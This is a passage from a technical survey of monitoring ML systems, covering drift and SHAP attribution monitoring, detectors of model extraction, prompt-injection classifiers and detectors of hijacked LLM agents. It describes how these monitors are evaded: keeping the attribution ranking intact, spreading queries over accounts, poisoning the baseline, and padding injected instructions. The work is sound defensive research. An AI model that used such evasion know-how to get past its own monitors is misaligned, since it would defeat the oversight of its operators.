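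Neither example, nor any of the experiments above, shows how often drift is harmless in deployed systems. Still, a SOC that received an alert for every harmless change, such as a leaning six, would soon stop reading the alerts.

One response is to measure how severe the shift is. Rabanser and colleagues use the classifier that separates old cases from new ones to pick the most unusual new cases. A person labels those, and the team checks whether the model got them right. They found that this required labeling only between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 of the cases. The method requires someone who can supply correct answers on demand, which for card payments might mean phoning a few dozen customers.

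However, severity has to be measured with the right metric. Suppose an attacker gets the fraud model to approve 300 more fraudulent payments a day. The share of fraud caught falls from 83% to 74%, but overall accuracy falls by only 0.007 percentage points, which any sensible filter would dismiss.

Another reply is to monitor subgroups, or "slices", which Naveed and colleagues list among the things teams watch. If someone altered the model to favour one type of merchant with 1% of the bank's payments, the number of those payments in the highest-risk band might fall from 840 a day to 42. The band would shrink by only 1% across the whole bank, from 84,000 payments a day to about 83,200, but by 95% within the subgroup, where the change would be easy to see.

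Like testing 87 features separately, testing many subgroups causes more false alarms, about 50 a day for 1,000 subgroups at the 5% level. Ba recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 5% times its rank divided by the number of tests. The monitor raises alerts for that result and all those before it. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 5% of the alerts will be false, and the procedure misses fewer real changes than a Bonferroni correction. The bank still has to think of the right subgroups, and an attacker can avoid them by spreading payments over many merchants.

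The third reply is to wait for the labels. Once they arrive, the bank can check which of its past alerts came before a real loss of accuracy and adjust its thresholds. The delay depends on the business, and du Pisanie and colleagues describe lenders who wait 12 months to learn whether a customer has defaulted. Even then, the sample may be too small to show whether accuracy has fallen. If a model predicts five defaults among 100 customers, eight or more will occur by chance about 13% of the time.

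## Experiments on shifts in feature importance

A model can start to rely on different features while the distributions of its inputs and scores stay the same. Drift tests on inputs or scores would not detect this change, however large the sample. Feature attributions can reveal it because they measure how much each feature contributed to each prediction.

### How Shapley values divide a prediction

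Most of these experiments use SHAP, which assigns each feature a share of the difference between a prediction and the model's average prediction. The shares are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members.

Imagine that an analyst learns a payment's features one at a time, in random order, and updates the expected fraud score after each one. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders:

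*Sⱼ* = Σ [ |*T*|! × (*p* − |*T*| − 1)! / *p*! ] × [ *v*(*T* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*T*) ]

The sum runs over every set *T* of features that leaves out feature *j*. There are *p* features in total, and *v*(*T*) is the score the analyst expects after learning only the features in *T*. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in *T* come before *j*.

The shares always add up to the whole difference, so if the same model gives two payments different scores, at least one feature's attribution must differ between them.

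### An altered model with the same scores

Suppose a model has two independent inputs, *a* and *b*, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The original model computes 3*a* + *b*, and someone changes it to *a* + 3*b*.

The inputs are the same as before. The predictions also have the same distribution, because both formulas give a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 9 + 1 = 10. In a model this simple, an input's attribution is its coefficient times its difference from its average, so the original attributions are 3*a* and *b*. The average absolute value of a standard normal variable is about 0.8.

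| | Original model, 3*a* + *b* | Altered model, *a* + 3*b* |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of predictions | 10 | 10 |
| Mean absolute attribution of *a* | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Mean absolute attribution of *b* | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Correlation between *a* and the prediction | 0.95 | 0.32 |

The last row shows that a monitor could catch this alteration without Shapley values, by checking how strongly each input correlates with the score. Attributions are more useful when features interact, as they do in the bank's fraud model, because the correlation with a single feature can miss an effect that depends on several.

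If the model also receives a third input, *c*, but ignores it, a jump of 1 in the average of *c* will leave the predictions and attributions unchanged. An input monitor will still raise an alert, a false alarm that attribution monitoring would avoid. At a bank, this might happen when a software update changes a field that the fraud model receives but never uses.

Mougan Navarro tested both situations on simulated data, with 50,000 cases in each group. In one simulation, two models learned different formulas, *x*²*y* and *xy*², from the same inputs. KS tests detected a difference in the attributions but not in the inputs or predictions. In the other, an irrelevant input shifted by one standard deviation. KS tests detected that shift but none in the predictions or attributions.

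### Averages and distributions

The mean absolute attribution measures a feature's global importance over a period as a single number. A monitor can also keep the distribution of attributions over individual predictions, which contains more information.

Suppose merchant type raises or lowers every fraud score by 0.05, on the scale the model uses before it converts the sum of its trees into a probability, so its mean absolute attribution is 0.05. An attacker then alters the model so that merchant type subtracts 5 from the score of every payment to one favoured type of merchant, which receives 0.5% of payments, and has no effect on the rest. The mean absolute attribution is still about 0.05, but the fraud probability of a payment to one of those merchants could fall from 0.91 to about 0.06. The distribution of attributions shows the change clearly, because 0.5% of them are now about a hundred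 times larger in magnitude than any in the baseline.

### Testing for a shift in attributions

Mougan Navarro's main method trains a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, as Rabanser and colleagues did with images, but uses only the cases' attributions as input. The old cases come from outside the model's training data. The classifier's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random new case as more likely to be new than a random old one, measured on cases held back from its own training. If the classifier can't separate the groups, the AUC will be near 50%. If the AUC is higher, the classifier's coefficients indicate which features' attributions have changed.

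Attributions can reveal changes in how inputs vary together. In one simulation, two inputs went from being independent to having a correlation of 0.2. Each input's own distribution stayed the same, so KS tests on the inputs detected no change (the p-values were 0.33 and 0.60). The model had learned to multiply the inputs, and Shapley values split the product equally between them, so each input's average attribution should rise from 0 to about 0.1. KS tests on the attributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. A prediction monitor could probably have caught the change too, since the average prediction should rise from 0 to 0.2.

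A further simulation gradually increased the correlation. Mougan Navarro also trained a model to predict people's incomes from US census data that excluded one ethnic group, then applied it to new data with a growing share of that group. The table gives the correlation between each monitor's reading and the size of the shift, where 1 means that they always rose together.

| What the monitor compared | Simulated change in correlation | New group, logistic regression model | New group, boosted-tree model |
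|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions, with a classifier | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Ranking of features by attribution | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Predictions, by Wasserstein distance | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, with a classifier | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Inputs, by KS test | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Inputs, with a classifier | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

(The Wasserstein distance measures how far the values in one distribution would have to move to match the other.)

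Attributions did well throughout, but their advantage was small. On the census data, a KS test on the inputs did just as well, and it needs no access to the model. In the simulation, the comparison with the input classifier may have been unfair because Mougan Navarro used logistic regression as the detector, and a logistic regression that only adds up the inputs can't detect a change in their correlation. The table also doesn't show how often each monitor would raise a false alarm.

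The classifier's AUC can be low even for a large shift. When half of the new census data came from a group absent from the model's training data, the AUC ranged from 52% to 62.5% across 42 combinations of model and detector. A team would therefore need to set its threshold separately for each model.

Rare changes are even harder to detect. If an alteration affects 1% of payments, even the best possible classifier can reach an AUC of only 50.5%, because the other 99% look the same as before. Distinguishing this from chance takes roughly 18,000 payments in each group, which the bank receives in a few minutes. If an attacker alters only 300 of the 4.2 million daily payments, detection would take about 84 days of payments in each group. A rule that flags any attribution far outside the baseline's range could work much faster if the attacker's change is large.

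It is also unclear how reliably the method identifies the features responsible for a shift. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) trained a model on 2014 Californian census data to predict which people had long commutes, then applied it to 2018 data from other parts of the United States. They found the largest shift in Puerto Rico and named citizenship as the most important feature. Mougan Navarro's later thesis describes the same task but reports the largest shift in Kansas, with place of birth among the main features. A security team that relied on the method could investigate the wrong feature.

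### Do attributions follow accuracy?

A change in attributions shows that the model is treating cases differently, but not that it is making more mistakes. Mougan Navarro tested how such changes relate to error on eight datasets where the model predicts a number, such as the strength of concrete. Each experiment sorted the data by one feature, trained a model on the middle third, and applied it to the whole range. A good monitor's reading should rise and fall with the model's error.

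Attributions were the second worst of the six methods at tracking the model's error. Averaged over six types of model, the gap between the monitor's reading and the actual error (both on a standard scale) was 0.86 for attributions, 0.68 for KS tests on the inputs, and 0.92 for the population stability index, which did worst. The best method, with a gap of 0.67, trains the model many times on random samples of the training data and measures how much the resulting predictions disagree.

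In *FMMO*, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) examined whether the most important features change when a model gets worse. They trained tree-based models on five datasets, added noise to the test inputs, and compared which features had the largest mean absolute attributions before and after.

On simulated data, noise cut one model's AUC from 94.7% to 84.6%, but the top five features and their order stayed the same. On data about crime in American communities, a stronger kind of noise cut the AUC from 90.2% to 81.1%, and only one of the original top three features stayed in the top three.

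The stable rankings make sense, because noise makes the recorded features less accurate but doesn't change the model. If a payment's amount is recorded incorrectly, the fraud model uses it the same way it would have used the correct amount.

Stable rankings can also hide harm to particular groups. Zafar and colleagues added noise to age and race in data used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The false positive rate rose from 38% to 70% for the protected group and from 10% to 36% for the other. Age was not among the top five features before or after, so an auditor checking only those five would not have noticed a problem with age.

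These results are evidence against monitoring the ranking of features, but they are less relevant to monitoring the full distribution of attributions, because a feature can lose half its influence and still rank first. Zafar and colleagues recommend combining several monitors and raising an alert if any of them detects a change. Their combination raised an alert in all 22 tests, including some in which the model's AUC barely moved. They did not test it on data without drift, so its false positive rate is unknown, and they acknowledge that it could cause alert fatigue.

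### Attribution monitoring in commercial tools

Cloud companies have sold attribution monitoring as a product. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* describes a tool that compares the ranking of features in live data with their ranking in the training data. It uses a score called normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG):

NDCG = Σ [ *a*(*f′ᵢ*) / log₂(*i* + 1) ] / Σ [ *a*(*fᵢ*) / log₂(*i* + 1) ]

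Here *fᵢ* is the feature that ranks *i*th in the training data, *f′ᵢ* is the one that ranks *i*th in the live data, and *a* is a feature's attribution in the training data. The score is 1 if the order is unchanged, and the tool raises an alert if the score is below 0.90.

AWS gives the example of a model for college admissions. In the training data, the attributions are 0.70 for test scores, 0.50 for grades and 0.05 for class rank. In the live data, the order is reversed:

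(0.05/1 + 0.50/1.58 + 0.70/2) / (0.70/1 + 0.50/1.58 + 0.05/2) = 0.69

The tool would raise an alert here and for the model that changed from 3*a* + *b* to *a* + 3*b*, which scores 0.80. But the formula uses the live attributions only to rank the features, so an attacker can avoid an alert by preserving their order. If the altered model computed 2.3*a* + 2.17*b*, its predictions would still have a variance of about 10, and the mean absolute attribution of *b* would more than double. Because *a* would still rank first, the score would be 1. The ranking method in Mougan Navarro's comparison, which also used NDCG, was the least consistent of the attribution methods there.

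The tool checks all the attributions together, so the alert doesn't show which feature caused it, according to AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*. But the tool also publishes each feature's global SHAP value to CloudWatch, Amazon's service for metrics and alarms, according to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Feature Drift Analysis*. A customer could set an alarm on each value and forward the alarms to a SIEM.

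AWS closed the monitoring service to new customers on July 30, 2026, though existing customers can keep using it. Classmethod (2026), which publishes summaries of AWS changes, lists the same date for the tool that calculates the attributions. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* says the suggested replacements cover attribution drift, but gives steps only for monitoring data quality, model quality and bias. New customers may therefore have to build monitoring for attribution drift themselves.

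Google offers a similar service. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* suggests using it to check whether an important feature has suddenly lost importance. Customers can set a separate threshold for each feature, which would help detect changes that leave the ranking intact. Google Cloud also reports that Google's own engineers monitor attributions when correct answers arrive late, as in fraud detection. This shows that the method is practical at a large company, but not how well it detects tampering.

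### Separating a changed model from changed traffic

In the first example, the mean absolute attribution of *a* fell from 2.4 to 0.8 because someone cut its coefficient from 3 to 1. It would have fallen by the same amount if the model had stayed the same and the values of *a* had become a third as spread out. Live attributions alone can't show which change occurred.

A fixed reference set can show whether a shift in feature attributions comes from a change in traffic. The bank stores a few thousand payments and runs them through the model every day. These payments never change, so if their attributions do, the cause must be the model or the way the software calculates attributions. If the live attributions shift and the reference ones don't, the traffic has changed.

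The bank should compare each reference payment's result with its earlier one, because comparing distributions can miss a serious change. If someone changes the model from 3*a* + *b* to −3*a* + *b*, the predictions and attributions keep the same distributions, since *a* is as likely to be negative as positive. But the model now lowers the scores it used to raise, which comparing individual payments would reveal.

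Comparing the two versions' scores would also reveal that the model had changed, and would take much less computation. Attributions are mainly useful for showing what has changed. After routine retraining, nearly every score will move a little, and attributions can show a reviewer that, for example, the new version relies more on merchant type. *DriftGuard* (2026) similarly uses changes in SHAP values to diagnose the causes of drift in supply-chain forecasts and help choose a remedy.

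Attributions can also reveal some changes that don't affect the score of any reference payment. To calculate *v*(*T*), the software may combine some features of one payment with features from others, so it runs the model on many combinations that the reference set doesn't contain. But it may miss a backdoor if none of those combinations includes the trigger.

The monitor has to calculate attributions from the live model. If it uses an approved copy, it will report no problem even after an intruder replaces the live model. The bank should also store the raw data for some reference payments, because a test that starts from precomputed features can't detect a fault in the software that computes them.

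### Choices that affect the attributions

Attributions depend on the background data, which the software uses to calculate the average prediction and fill in unknown features. For the model 3*a* + *b*, the attribution of *a* is three times the value of *a* minus its background average. If the team updates the background data and the average of *a* rises from 0 to 1, every attribution of *a* falls by 3, even though the model and the payment are the same. The team should therefore keep the background data fixed across comparisons.

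Choosing a method is harder when features are correlated. Suppose a model computes 3*a*, and another input, *c*, always equals *a*. The "interventional" method fills in unknown features without regard to the known ones, so it assigns the whole effect to *a* and nothing to *c*. The "observational" method accounts for the correlation, and since knowing *c* is as good as knowing *a*, it assigns 1.5*a* to each.

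Mougan Navarro points out that only the interventional method guarantees an attribution of zero for a feature that the model ignores. The thesis mostly uses an observational version, and its test with an irrelevant input worked partly because the inputs were independent. With correlated inputs, an observational monitor might raise an alert about a feature that the model never uses. But the interventional method can create impossible payments, such as one of €5,000 whose amount in local currency is €20, and the model's outputs for such payments may mean little.

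With 87 features, the formula's sum for each feature has about 8 × 10²⁵ terms, but software for tree models uses a much faster shortcut. At 50 milliseconds per payment, the bank would need about 58 hours of processor time to explain a day's 4.2 million payments, or just over eight minutes for a sample of 10,000. Mougan Navarro found that LIME, which fits a simple model around each prediction, took far longer than SHAP for tree models.

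Attributions also can't reveal a change that affects only the correct answers, as the earlier example of two identical-looking weeks showed. Once the bank has new labels, it can train a second model on them and compare the two models' attributions for the same payments. Mougan Navarro's simulation with two formulas shows how this could work. The comparison would show which features now relate differently to fraud, but the bank would still have to wait for the labels.

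Explanations can also be manipulated, so someone who controls a model may be able to make its attributions look harmless even when its decisions are harmful.

### Language models

The fraud model receives the same 87 features for every payment, so a monitor can compare this week's attributions for merchant type with last week's. A language model receives a sequence of tokens that varies in length and content. The fifth token of one prompt has no particular connection to the fifth token of another, so there is no obvious way to line up their attributions for comparison.

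A fraud model outputs one score, but a language model's answer may contain hundreds of tokens, so the analyst has to choose what to explain, such as the log-probability of the whole answer. To estimate how much each prompt token contributes, the analyst has to run the model on many versions of the prompt with some tokens removed, and the remaining text may make no sense.

A long prompt has too many possible versions to test them all, so the software tests a random sample, and the attributions vary from one run to the next. Even with ordinary tables of data, Zafar and colleagues avoided LIME because they could not have told whether a change in its explanations came from drift or from random sampling.

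A simpler approach would be to treat the designer's instructions, the customer's message and the retrieved documents as three features, so the calculation would need only eight versions of each prompt. If the documents suddenly contributed much more to the bank assistant's answers, someone might have hidden instructions in them, or customers might be asking more questions that the documents answer.

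Mougan Navarro calls the use of attribution monitoring on text and on transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, an open question. The monitors AWS suggests for language models instead score the answers for qualities such as safety, relevance and tone. A company that runs its own language model can also examine the model's internal activations, which doesn't require removing parts of the prompt.

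## Experiments on detecting hostile inputs and query patterns

A drift test compares whole populations, so it can easily miss an attacker who sends a few hundred requests among millions. Other detectors score smaller units, such as a single request, account or session, and alert on those that look hostile. Many are adapted from general anomaly detectors.

### From normal traffic to an alert

An anomaly detector needs examples of normal behaviour but not of attacks. One common type is the isolation forest, which Naveed and colleagues list in their 2025 review among the methods that learn without labels. It identifies unusual cases by how easily they separate from the rest.

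Suppose a thief with a list of stolen cards sends small payments through an online shop to learn which ones the fraud model lets through. The bank could look for this as follows (the numbers are invented):

1. For every online merchant and every hour, the bank records the number of payments, the number of different cards, the share of payments the model blocked, and the typical difference between one amount and the next. With 20,000 merchants, that makes 480,000 records a day.
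2. The bank trains the forest on a month of these records. Each tree takes 256 of them at random, picks one of the four numbers, splits the records at a random value, and keeps splitting until every record is alone.
3. Each new record gets the score 2^(−*h*/10.2). Here *h* is the number of splits needed to isolate the record, averaged over all trees, and 10.2 is the number to expect for an ordinary record. An ordinary record therefore scores about 0.5. One with 300 payments from 290 cards, a third of them blocked, might be alone after four splits and score 0.76.
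4. The bank sets the threshold on a second month of normal traffic, at the score that only one record in 10,000 exceeds. It should then expect 48 false alerts a day.
5. When a record exceeds the threshold, the bank sends the merchant, the hour, the score and the four numbers to its SIEM.

Other detectors calculate the score differently. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each record into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. It usually does worse on records unlike those it trained on, so the reconstruction error serves as the score. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a record *x* lies from the average record *μ*:

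distance = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)]

The matrix Σ holds the variances of the four numbers and the correlations between them. This distance can flag a merchant whose payments and cards are each within the normal range but rarely occur in that combination.

These scores measure how unusual activity is, not how hostile it is. A shop that starts selling concert tickets at noon may well score higher than a thief who tests one card at each of 300 shops.

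### Single adversarial inputs

Evasion is hard for anomaly detection to catch because the attacker chooses the input to look normal. Some detectors therefore test whether a prediction depends on fine details by simplifying the input, running the model again and comparing the two outputs. The bank could round a payment's amount to the nearest €10 and recompute the score. If the score jumped from 0.12 to 0.80, an attacker might have chosen the original amount to fall just on the safe side of a split in the model's trees.

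A thief who knows about this check can look for a payment that scores low both before and after rounding. Detectors of adversarial images have the same weakness. Their detection rates have repeatedly fallen once attackers took the detector into account, and the implausibly good results that Tramèr examined usually came from testing on fixed attacks.

If the bank blocks every payment the detector flags, the thief can use that feedback to learn to evade the detector by trial and error, as with the fraud model itself. If the detector only sends alerts to the SIEM, the thief learns much less, but the payment goes through.

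Model extraction is even harder to detect from single requests, because each query may be ordinary. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested two general detectors on individual extraction queries sent to language models. DATE, a text anomaly detector, had an AUC of 49.5%, no better than guessing. The other detector used the Mahalanobis distance and reached 70.1%.

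### PRADA and the distances between queries

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) proposed in *PRADA* to examine how a client's successive queries are related. Extraction attacks at the time often began with a few natural images and created synthetic ones by changing every pixel by a fixed step. If the step is 0.1 and an image has 784 pixels, each new image is at a distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the one it came from (unless some pixels reach their limits). The distances between such queries therefore cluster around certain values, while those between ordinary queries roughly follow a normal distribution.

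For each new query, PRADA finds the distance to the nearest earlier query that the model put in the same class. To save memory, it compares the query only with a selection of earlier ones that are reasonably far apart. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards those more than three standard deviations from the average and calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic:

*W* = (Σ *aᵢx*₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (*xᵢ* − *x̄*)²

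The *x*₍ᵢ₎ are the distances sorted from smallest to largest, *x̄* is their average, and the constants *aᵢ* come from the sorted values expected from a normal distribution. *W* is close to 1 if the distances fit a normal distribution. PRADA raises an alert if *W* falls below a threshold.

On a model that recognises handwritten digits, PRADA detected three attacks after 120, 130 and 5,560 queries, with no false alarms. The late detection of the third attack is less serious because that attack sends random images for its first 5,000 queries and learns slowly.

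A model for traffic signs was harder to protect. At the threshold that gave no false alarms, PRADA missed one of four attacks because that attack used larger steps, which made the distances between its queries similar to those between natural images. With a stricter threshold, PRADA caught the attack after 440 queries and raised false alarms in 0.1% of 50-query blocks. That rate excludes a test that simulated cars photographing the same sign as they approached it, in which PRADA raised many false alarms.

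Juuti and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the method and its threshold and adds dummy queries until the distances look normal. The dummy queries would number at least three to ten times the queries in the attack itself. One attack of 1,600 queries needed 14,274 more. These are lower estimates, because the researchers chose suitable distances without creating images that produced them, and their simple attempts to create such images failed.

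Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that splitting the attack over several accounts is much easier. With 100 queries from each of 100 accounts, an attacker would get 10,000 answers before PRADA ran any tests. Attackers can also use only natural images. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA works on attacks meant to produce adversarial examples but is insensitive to attacks that copy a model's general abilities. One of these, KnockoffNets, queries the model with images from other collections.

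### Extraction from language models

When Liu and colleagues applied PRADA to text, it raised alarms on 51.6% of normal users' query streams and 49.0% of attackers' streams, so the alarms weren't useful for identifying attackers.

Liu and colleagues' own detector turns each query in a window of 1,500, from one account or many, into an embedding. It then uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare the window with 20 random samples of past normal traffic. The threshold is set so that only 5% of comparisons between two normal samples exceed it. Liu and colleagues adapted the other two methods to work on the same windows. The table gives the share of windows that raised an alert, averaged over 14 pairs of attack and normal traffic.

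| Attacker's share of queries | MMD | Mahalanobis distance | PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% | 58.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

MMD's false alarm rate is below the expected 5%, probably because averaging 20 comparisons smooths out chance differences. The detector needed large windows. In a test on five of the pairs, with attacker queries making up 5% of each window, it caught 74.4% of 1,500-query windows but only 1.2% of 100-query windows.

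The setting may have been easier than real traffic. In some of the pairs, normal users sent text for one narrow task, such as film reviews, while the attacker sent Wikipedia sentences, so the test could succeed by detecting a change of topic. Khilar tried the MMD method on real chat traffic, where ordinary users also change topics. The method raised alarms in 11.6% of the weeks without an attack and caught 60% of campaigns built from maths problems.

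Liu and colleagues tested an informed attacker on one dataset. The attacker chose queries that resembled normal traffic, which reduced detection at a 5% share from 84% to 70% and the copied model's accuracy from 76% to 67%. At shares of 10% or more, the detector still caught every window.

Poisoning the baseline hurt detection much more. When 5% of the baseline traffic came from the attacker, the detector caught only 0.3% of windows with a 5% attack share, because they looked normal. It also raised alarms on 62.7% of clean windows, because they no longer matched the baseline.

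### Groups of accounts

Khilar's group-level tests look for accounts whose topics differ from normal traffic in the same direction. Khilar developed three such tests on one set of weeks, then ran them unchanged on 17 later weeks. They detected 86% to 100% of the maths campaigns, with false alarms in about 2% of the samples.

The attacker could respond by mixing in ordinary prompts. When these made up half of each account's queries, two of the tests caught nothing. The third, which measures only the direction in which each account departs from normal traffic and not how far, still caught 50% to 96%.

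Evading detection made the collected answers less useful for training. Khilar trained a small model on the answers each campaign would collect and measured how much it improved at school maths. Campaigns that evaded every test produced at most 42% of the improvement from an undisguised campaign. This figure comes from one small model and one subject. It may not apply to an attacker who resells access and can copy the answers to customers' questions, because those customers provide an unlimited supply of natural queries.

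Attackers evaded the tests even more effectively by growing a campaign slowly during the weeks used to set the thresholds. Detection by the best test fell from 98% to 32%, and the other two detected almost nothing. Khilar also found no usable test when the attacker controlled 2.5% of accounts or fewer, a more realistic share than the 14% to 50% in the main experiments. When a harmless group ran a maths benchmark from ten accounts, the tests raised false alarms in 87% to 100% of weeks.

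Request times can help find the rest of a campaign. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, uses only two facts about each request: when it arrived and when the answer finished. Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 accounts, and each copy starts a new request as soon as its last one ends. About eight accounts are busy at any moment, so the total hardly varies. With 40 independent customers, it would vary much more. One of Khilar's measures compares the two situations:

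*R* = variance of the number of busy accounts / sum of the variances of the individual accounts

*R* is about 1 for independent customers and less than 1 for accounts that take turns. If exactly eight of the 40 accounts were busy at every moment, *R* would be 0.

Given 20% of a group's accounts, the method ranked the group's other accounts above unrelated ones with an AUC of 92% to 100% within 20 minutes. This held for several ways of sharing accounts, in a live test with 742 accounts and in records of 1,611 to 3,069 accounts from a commercial service.

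These are infrastructure metrics, and a log line with a start time and a duration contains both, so a SIEM might be able to detect part of an extraction campaign without seeing any text. But the method needs a few accounts that another detector has already identified. Without them, a search of the commercial records failed to find the rotating groups that Khilar had added.

The timing also looks the same for a campaign and for a company that spreads its work over several accounts. An informed attacker can avoid detection by permanently assigning one account to each copy of the program. This doesn't slow the attacker if usage limits are loose, but it cut the attacker's speed to between 55% and 61% of normal when limits were tight and few copies could run at once.

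### Prompt injection classifiers

The defence against prompt injection that needs the least compute is a small classifier that scans each tool output, such as an email or a web page, before the assistant processes it.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared 15 of these classifiers with two general language models acting as judges. To get realistic harmless text, Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two sets of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and recorded what the tools returned. Liu then planted published attacks in the data and replayed the calls. The third dataset, BIPIA, has attacks hidden in emails, tables and answers about code. For some of the detectors, the table shows the share of attacks caught when the threshold allowed 1% false positives.

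| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, from Meta (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard had the highest BIPIA score but missed nearly every attack in AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA, which explains the high score. The training data also included 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. When the texts appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks from its training data and 55.8% of the others. So it probably learned to recognize a certain kind of document more than to recognize attacks.

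False alarms can also stop an assistant from working. With its standard threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless AgentDojo outputs, including the message "Password updated." Blocking those outputs would have interrupted 59.8% of the tasks, while Horizon-Labs would have interrupted none. Even at a 1% false positive rate, a task with ten tool outputs has about a 10% chance of being interrupted if the errors are independent.

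The detection rates would probably be lower in real use. Liu set each 1% threshold on the same harmless texts used in the test, and tested only fixed attacks. Liu therefore calls the rates upper bounds, citing work by Nasr and colleagues on defences that failed once attackers adapted to them. Most detectors also missed instructions to do something harmless but irrelevant to the user's request. The best detection rate on these, excluding PIGuard's, was 39%.

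### Sequences of tool calls

A hijacked agent has to act through its tools, so its tool calls may reveal an attack that the text classifier missed. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested how much of the tool-call record a detector needs. The main dataset had 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had changed the arguments or results of tool calls.

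The detector reached an AUC of 64.0% when it had only the tool names, the length of each result and a code computed from the arguments. With embeddings of the arguments and results, the same kind of detector reached 91.7%, and a simpler model built from decision trees reached 97.5%. Therefore, telemetry that omits the arguments and results, as OpenTelemetry's does by default, probably misses most of the evidence of such attacks.

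The tree model caught 92.7% of attacks and flagged 7.1% of normal sessions. If 2% of sessions were attacks, only about 21% of its alerts would be for real attacks. All the attacked sessions came from one language model, while the normal ones came from eight, so the detector may partly have been detecting that model's style.

Zavrak kept the tasks in the training and test sets separate. With a random split instead, the detector without text appeared to reach 89.8%, because it had learned which tools each task used.

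*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines 11 earlier evaluations. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and only one evaluation included attackers who adapted to the detector. For example, *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a method that learns the stable steps in an agent's normal work and checks whether new sessions meet the conditions for each step. About half its test sessions were abnormal, and Abbasi and colleagues found no test of how well the method works when conditions change.

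They then ran their own tests of AlignmentCheck, a published prompt that makes a language model judge whether each action serves the user's request, and of five detectors trained on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic agent sessions. The table shows results for AlignmentCheck and three of the five detectors, and its last column gives their results on AgentDojo without further training.

| Detector | AUC on AgentDrift | Correct alerts if 2% of sessions are attacks | AUC on AgentDojo |
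|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on tool names and general behaviour | 87.9% | 7.6% | 47.3% |
| Neural network that reads the sequence of tools | 93.6% | 23.8% | 51.3% |
| Word counts from the full text | 99.9% | At least 77% | 52.0% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 85.6% | 7.3% | 93.0% |

None of the trained detectors did better than chance on the second dataset. The word-count detector had probably learned the templates used to generate the AgentDrift sessions. AgentDojo also allows a shortcut, because searching for five fixed phrases separates its attacks from normal sessions almost perfectly. AlignmentCheck needed no training on either dataset and worked on both, but it flagged 17.3% of normal AgentDojo sessions. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, it flagged only 3.8% of normal AgentDojo sessions but 31.3% of harmless AgentDrift sessions.

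New tools also caused false alarms. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names from the neural network, its false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Randomly hiding some names during training kept the rate between 5% and 7%, a simple precaution for a bank that expects to give its assistant new tools.

In their only test of evasion, they added 1,200 characters to the text containing the attacker's instructions, because the detectors had learned to associate short tool outputs with attacks. The share of attacks caught fell from 77.1% to 3.3% for the logistic regression and from 68.2% to zero for the neural network. They did not check whether the longer instructions would still have fooled the agent.

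### Choosing what to score

In these experiments, which attacks a detector can find depends largely on the unit it scores. A hostile instruction may be visible in a single tool output. Data theft may combine two permitted actions, such as looking up a customer and sending an email, that are suspicious only together. An extraction campaign may use accounts that look ordinary but share an unusual range of topics.

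How queries can be grouped for testing also depends on the system. The fraud model has only one client, the bank's payment gateway, so testing by account, as PRADA does, would mix together the payments of every customer and thief. The bank has to group payments by card, merchant or device instead, and a thief who knows which grouping it uses can spread payments across several groups.

| Experiment | Unit scored | Informed attacker | Share of attacks | New kinds of attack |
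|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | Account | Yes, cost estimated | All or none of an account's queries | No attack data needed, but missed one attack at some thresholds |
| MMD on language-model queries | Window of 1,500 queries | Yes, on one dataset | 5% to 100% of queries | No attack data needed |
| Topics of accounts | Group of accounts | Yes, several strategies | Mostly 14% to 50% of accounts | No attack data needed |
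| Timing of requests | Group of accounts | Yes | Groups hidden among real accounts | Yes, new ways of sharing accounts |
| Prompt injection classifiers | Tool output | No | Reported at 1% false positives | Yes, on three datasets |
| Zavrak's tool-call detector | Session | No | 86% of sessions in the main dataset | New tasks, but the same attack methods |
| Abbasi and colleagues' tool-call tests | Session | Only added text | Calculated for 1% to 10% of sessions | Yes, on a second dataset |

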